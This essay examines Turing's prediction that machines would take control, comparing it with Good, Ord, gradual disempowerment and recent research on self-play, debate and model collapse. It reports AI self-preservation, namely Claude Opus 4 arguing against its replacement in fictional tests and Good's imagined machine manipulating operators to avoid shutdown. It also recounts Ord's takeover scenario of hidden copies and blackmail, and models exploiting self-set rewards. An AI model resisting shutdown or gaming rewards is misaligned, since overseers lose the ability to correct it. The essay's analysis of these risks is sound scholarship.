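I. J. Good had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park and shared his interest in machine intelligence. In 1959 he wrote that once people had a good enough machine, they could set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. He wrote that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Turing doesn't discuss machines that design machines, or what aims machines should have, in the closing passage of his lecture.

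Good's better-known version dates from 1965. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design machines better than itself. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Russell notes that people who quote the paragraph usually leave out its caveats, as has also happened with Turing. Good begins the paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he wasn't simply giving a warning.

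The argument shows that improvement could continue, but not that it must speed up. Russell compares the process to a chemical explosion, in which each reaction releases enough energy to start more than one other, but concedes that returns might diminish. If the first redesign added ten units of ability, for instance, and each later one half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed twenty. Turing's claim about outstripping is weaker than Good's and easier to defend, since it requires only that machines pass us.

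Good's remarks of 1970 explain more fully how an intelligent machine could gain control. He wrote that some people had suggested being ready to switch off the ultraintelligent machine's power. He replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, advising that they be paid well and be older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could later replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed or, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. The machine starts by only giving advice, which Turing's machine could do through its typewriter. For it to gain control, people would have to keep accepting its advice, even about the switch, and it would have to want to stay on. Good concluded that we must keep an eye on the "motivation" of machines, as we should with politicians.

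Some histories of AI risk rely on Good and skip the lecture. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) moves from Turing's 1950 paper to Good's 1965 paper in its account of early ideas. *History of AI Risk Thought*, by pedrochaves and colleagues, cites Turing only for what he said in 1950 about machines holding conversations. It credits Good with the first explicit statement of the risk, in 1970, even though it is based on Muehlhauser's work and Muehlhauser's timeline includes both the lecture and Good's 1959 remark about extermination.

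### Sudden seizure or slow handover

People who quote Turing's "take control" may have quite different events in mind. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) considers an AI system seizing control to be the most plausible existential risk from AI, meaning a risk to humanity's whole future. He imagines a system that hides copies of itself across the internet, takes over other computers, steals money, and pays or blackmails people to act for it. He argues that the system would not need robots, because Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan gained power by using words to get other people to fight. The system would also have "effective immortality" through its backups, and perhaps millions of cooperating copies. These features resemble a passage that most people leave out when they quote the lecture, in which Turing says the machines would not die and could converse with each other. In the main text, however,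 Ord credits similar warnings only to "leading figures from the early days of AI".

Ord separates this from a "slow slide" in which people hand more and more power to AI systems. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues called such a process "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI does more of the work that once made them necessary. This can happen without any machine planning it or fighting for it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly distinguishes "active" loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine people, from "passive" loss of control. It connects the passive kind with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations complacently.

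Competition could push people to hand control to machines even when they can see it coming. Muehlhauser quotes a writer named Cade, who argued in 1966 that any nation with a superhuman machine would want to use it for major decisions. The machine would give worse advice if the nation restricted its information, but without those restrictions the nation would virtually surrender to its judgement. Other nations would then have to do the same or accept domination by those that had.

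Muehlhauser's heading suggests a fast takeover, and Tegmark and Omohundro write about malicious AI that finds and exploits weaknesses in our defences. Russell worries about machines that take pre-emptive steps to protect their objectives, but also about people who become "lotus eaters" while machines run civilisation for them. Turing's only clue to what he meant is his reference to Butler's novel *Erewhon*, which points to a slow takeover. Anyone who quotes the lecture in support of a sudden seizure but cuts this reference therefore omits evidence for the slower reading. *Superintelligence Strategy* would have benefited from keeping it, because the paper describes a society that gradually yields its decisions to indispensable systems, which is close to what the novel's enemies of machinery warn about. The clue is not decisive, since Turing may have remembered the outcome of Butler's argument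 better than its details.

People could also lose control without any machine gaining it. The ways of losing control listed in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) include being unable to set or reset goals, and failures in the loop through which people monitor and correct a system. If a whole society lost control in these ways and no machine took it, Turing's prediction would still be false.

### What Turing's name adds

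Turing's name is most useful for answering the charge that only cranks believe in AI takeover. Russell quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who remembered that around 2007 most people dismissed AI risk as a belief of "random Internet crackpots". The lecture shows that the idea is much older than the internet or today's AI companies, and that one of the people who understood computers best was willing to state it in public. Some practical literature now cites the lecture too, including *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which lists it among its references along with reports on emergency preparedness.

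The *International AI Safety Report* names Turing, Good and Wiener as pioneers who expressed concern about loss of control. Three experts who reached the same conclusion independently would be better evidence than one, and Muehlhauser defended his timeline partly by saying that it helps people judge how often this happens. But these three were not very independent of one another. Turing took his picture of the takeover from Butler, and Good had been Turing's colleague. Wiener probably knew Butler's predictions too, since Freethink's article about him reproduces a book excerpt on automation that refers to them.

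Turing's argument doesn't show that greater intelligence brings control, and citing him doesn't fill that gap. People who want to show it have to argue for it themselves, as Russell does when he compares our position with that of gorillas, whose future depends on what humans allow. The comparison doesn't depend on Turing's lecture, and it has some force, although gorillas did not design humans or decide how to train them.

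Anyone who relies on Turing's authority for one forecast must also consider his others. He called the danger remote, thought a machine would need at least 100 years to stand a chance in an unrestricted test, and wrote in his 1950 paper that the statistical evidence for telepathy was "overwhelming". Russell himself tells a story about the risk of trusting eminent scientists. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and within twenty-four hours Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

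Burden and colleagues quote a passage from Turing's 1950 paper in which he admits that he has no very convincing positive arguments for his views, and says that conjectures do no harm as long as the reader can tell them from proved facts. In the 1951 lecture, he marked his prediction that machines would outstrip human intellect as a conjecture with the words "it seems probable that", which Tegmark and Omohundro leave out when they quote it.

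## Turing's reasons set against the machines of 2026

Turing had to guess about learning machines because nobody had built one. People now use them every day, mostly as large language models. These programs, such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge quantities of human writing and then from rewards for good answers. They differ from Turing's design in most details, but researchers can use them to check some of his reasons for expecting machines to take control.

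### Not dying

Turing was right that the machines would not die, in the sense that what a language model has learned can be copied and restored. It is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of its network affects the next. When training ends, the developer has a very large file of weights, and anyone with that file and suitable chips can run the model. Copies in different buildings do the same calculation. Developers also save the weights at intervals during training. If a run goes wrong, they load an earlier save and continue from there, much as Turing's mechanic would have done.

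Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, counts immortality among the great advantages that machines have over people. In his abstract for *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023), a public lecture in Cambridge for the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, he considers computers that save power by exploiting the quirks of their analog hardware. He calls this kind of computation mortal because the knowledge dies with the hardware. A younger machine can acquire that knowledge only by imitating the older one's outputs, and in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023) Hinton remarks that education is slow and painful. Much the same is true of brains. The abstract for Hinton's June 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol calls digital machines immortal for as long as their weights survive somewhere.

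Copying also lets machines share what they learn without talking. Suppose *n* copies start with the same weights, *w*, and each studies different data. If copy *i* finds that its data call for a change of Δ<sub>i</sub>, every copy can adopt the average change:

new weights = *w* + (Δ<sub>1</sub> + … + Δ<sub>n</sub>)/*n*.

When copies of the same network share what they learn, each benefits from data that only the others have seen. Hinton says this makes digital minds millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information. This is a better reason to expect machines to pull ahead than Turing's, since his machines could only exchange typed remarks. But the sharing works only among copies of the same network, and at present developers arrange it during training.

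Hinton doesn't seem to have taken the argument from Turing. None of these three abstracts mentions Turing, and in a podcast interview with GV (2022), an investment firm, Hinton names him only as someone who took an early interest in neural networks. A journalist made the connection with Turing's lecture. Reporting on Hinton's warnings in Cambridge, the New Statesman (2023) quoted Turing on machines outstripping us and taking control, and said that Hinton now shared Turing's fear. The quotation omits Turing's remarks that the machines would not die and could converse with each other, which are the lines closest to Hinton's own argument.

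Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, or uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It still retires models, because the cost of keeping them available rises roughly in line with their number. On 5 January 2026, Claude Opus 3 became the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Stored weights do nothing until someone loads them, but the company hopes to make past models public again at some point, according to its *Model deprecations*.

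A language model's saved weights also preserve less than Turing had in mind. His learning machine kept a record of everything anyone had said to it. The weights hold what the model learned in training and normally stay fixed while people use it, so whatever it picks up in a session is lost at the end unless other software saves notes. People also own the file of weights, pay to store it and decide whether to run it, so they have the same control over the model that the mechanic had over Turing's machine.

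### Conversing

Turing did not explain how two machines in conversation would tell which of their new ideas were good. In a game, the rules provide a test because they determine who wins. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. After three days it beat an earlier champion version of AlphaGo by 100 games to 0, and after forty days it was stronger than every previous version.

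Language models can also improve by playing games, and the gains carry over to other subjects. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had small models play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against themselves. One model's average on eight reasoning tests rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although nothing in the games resembled the test questions. Training it to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average only to 39.7%. But the self-play training was fragile. The same network played both sides, and it stopped writing out its reasoning after about 200 training steps unless the researchers compared each side's results with that side's usual score.

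Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, also trained a model without problems written by humans. The model invents programming puzzles and tries to solve them, and a computer marks the answers by running the code. The reward for inventing a puzzle is 1 − *r*, where *r* is the share of attempts that succeed, but a puzzle the model never solves gets 0. A puzzle solved in two attempts out of eight gets 0.75. The scheme therefore favours problems just within the model's reach. One version gained 10.9 points on mathematics after practising only on code. In Turing's terms, the computer that runs the code operates the pleasure and pain keys in place of the schoolmaster.

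Few subjects have answers that a machine can check. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, found that self-play research clusters in those that do, such as mathematics and programming. Even there, the gains can run out. A small mathematics model's score rose from 37.1 to 40.3 points over three rounds of training on a selection of its own answers, but further rounds added little or lowered the score.

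Where nothing can check the answers, models have to judge each other's work, and they are easy to fool. Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 150 cases in which length, formatting or tone might mislead a judge. Without explicit marking criteria, the models' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, about what guessing would give. With criteria, it ranged from 64% to 84%, but somebody has to supply good criteria.

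Machines that reward themselves can get worse. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which a model treated the majority of its own answers as correct. It improved at first, then learned to exploit the reward, and its performance suddenly collapsed. Another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), reports a study that found that self-play collapses by default when it lacks either a filter on its training data or a reward tied to reality.

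Training a model on its own writing can also degrade the model. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on real text, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Rare material tends to disappear first, because a finite sample easily misses it. If something turns up once in a thousand passages, a sample of a thousand passages has about a 37% chance of missing it (0.999<sup>1,000</sup>), and a later model that learns only from that sample cannot recover it.

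The damage was minor when each generation kept a random tenth of the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that developers can avoid collapse by keeping the real text and adding generated text to it. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, found that training models on each other's outputs can introduce them to concepts missing from their own data, but can also make them perform more alike.

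Experiments in which models debate are closest to the conversation Turing described. Typically, several copies of a model answer a question separately, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. The group usually beats a single copy, but most of the gain comes from the vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested groups of five on seven tests. A single copy of one model averaged 72.1%. A group using the most common form of debate averaged 73.8% after two rounds and 70.5% after five. Voting on the five original answers, without any discussion, gave 76.9%.

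Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation, in which each agent keeps a tally of the answers it favours. Suppose the tally stands at 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so the agent answers correctly 60% of the time. It reads one reply from an equally good peer and adds it to the tally. There is a 60% chance that the reply is right, which raises the agent's accuracy to 4/6, and a 40% chance that it is wrong, which lowers it to 3/6. On average the agent ends up with

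0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6,

exactly where it started. Discussion changes individual minds but doesn't bring them closer to the truth on average. The model leaves out the possibility that an agent recognises a good argument when it reads one, which is presumably what Turing was counting on. When Choi and colleagues arranged for correct answers to have more influence than wrong ones, debate did improve.

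The vote in that study also took less computation, since it ended before the debate began. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared the two methods more fairly by giving each the same number of answers. Across 23 small models, three agents debating for three rounds averaged 84.4%, a vote on nine independent answers averaged 84.8%, and a single answer averaged 80.4%. The debates used 3.4 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) as the votes, because the agents repeatedly reread each other's answers. The debates corrected more errors than they introduced, but nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange.

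Copies of one model may also agree too readily. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found that agents adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time, and that debate was no more accurate than letting each agent check its own work. Both 2026 studies used small models. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because the strongest ones already score so well on the usual tests that debate can improve their results very little. The strongest models might therefore still gain from conversation on harder problems.

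Models talking to each other tend to fall into habits when they have no problem to solve. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models discuss 20 controversial topics with copies of themselves for 20 turns, and each model drifted towards its own style whatever the topic. They also cite Anthropic's finding that in more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the copies went from philosophy to thanking each other and ended up exchanging symbols. These exchanges do not seem to have sharpened the models' wits in the way Turing expected.

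### Outstripping us

Turing's predictions about imitation are the easiest to check. He predicted that by about 2000, interrogators trying to tell a person from a machine would be right at most 70% of the time. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 284 students and online workers and analysed 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine for up to five minutes and then chose which was the person. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Interrogators took it for the human in 73% of its games, so they were right in only 27%.

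Turing's threshold was low, since a machine can meet it by fooling the interrogator three times in ten. GPT-4.5 fooled interrogators 36% of the time even without the persona, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, did so 23% of the time. But Jones and Bergen say that no earlier system had passed the test, and that interrogators in other recent three-way tests had caught older language models more than 90% of the time. On this evidence, Turing's forecasts for the end of the century were about 25 years too early.

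That counts against Proudfoot's claim in 2018 that there was no reason to doubt Turing's predictions. By then, the twentieth century had ended without a machine that met them. His 1952 estimate, of at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred, will have been too cautious if a machine passes a much stricter test than the 2025 one before 2052. The 2025 test doesn't settle the matter, because the games were short and 61% of them included small talk. Interrogators did best when they said something strange or tried a standard trick for making a language model misbehave.

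Passing for a person is also different from surpassing one. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who judged a witness to be human because it lacked knowledge any AI should have. A machine with more general knowledge than people must therefore hide it to pass.

Only faint evidence supports the snowball effect that Turing hoped for in 1952. When Zhao and colleagues used their self-play training on coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, the models gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. The largest model gained the most, but this does not show that a single model speeds up as it learns. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* reports a study in which the gains from self-training levelled off below what models achieved with correct answers from outside.

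Machines can be strong at one task and weak at another, but Turing wrote of them outstripping us as if intellect were a single ability. They overtook people at Go years ago, yet the models that Yu and colleagues tested in 2026 were still easily misled by the length, formatting or tone of an answer.

### Taking control

This evidence concerns only how capable machines are, so it does not settle whether they will take control. The signs of machines seizing power would also differ from the signs of people gradually handing it over.

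A machine that seized control would need an aim its makers didn't intend, and there are early signs that such aims can arise. Anthropic's commitments on preserving models describe fictional test scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 faced replacement and argued for its continued existence. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left it none, it behaved in ways that worried the company. Zhao and colleagues found that one model trained on its own puzzles occasionally wrote disturbing reasoning, which they call an "uh-oh moment". Turing had expected teaching a machine to produce unwanted by-products like these. But behaviour in a fictional scenario may not carry over to a real one, and objecting to its replacement doesn't give a machine the means to prevent it.

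Handing over control does not require such aims. Turing reserved the jobs of setting and marking problems for the schoolmaster, but Zhao and colleagues gave the first to their model and the second to a computer, partly because good problems written by people are scarce.

Handing a single task to a machine gives it no power over anybody, but thousands of such steps, each taken for a good reason, might give machines that power, as in *Erewhon* and the gradual disempowerment scenario. Much depends on whether people can still take a task back. An office that has let AI do its work for ten years may have nobody left who knows how to do it, even if its managers are free to switch the AI off. Experiments on self-play, debate and imitation don't measure how many decisions have already become hard to take back.
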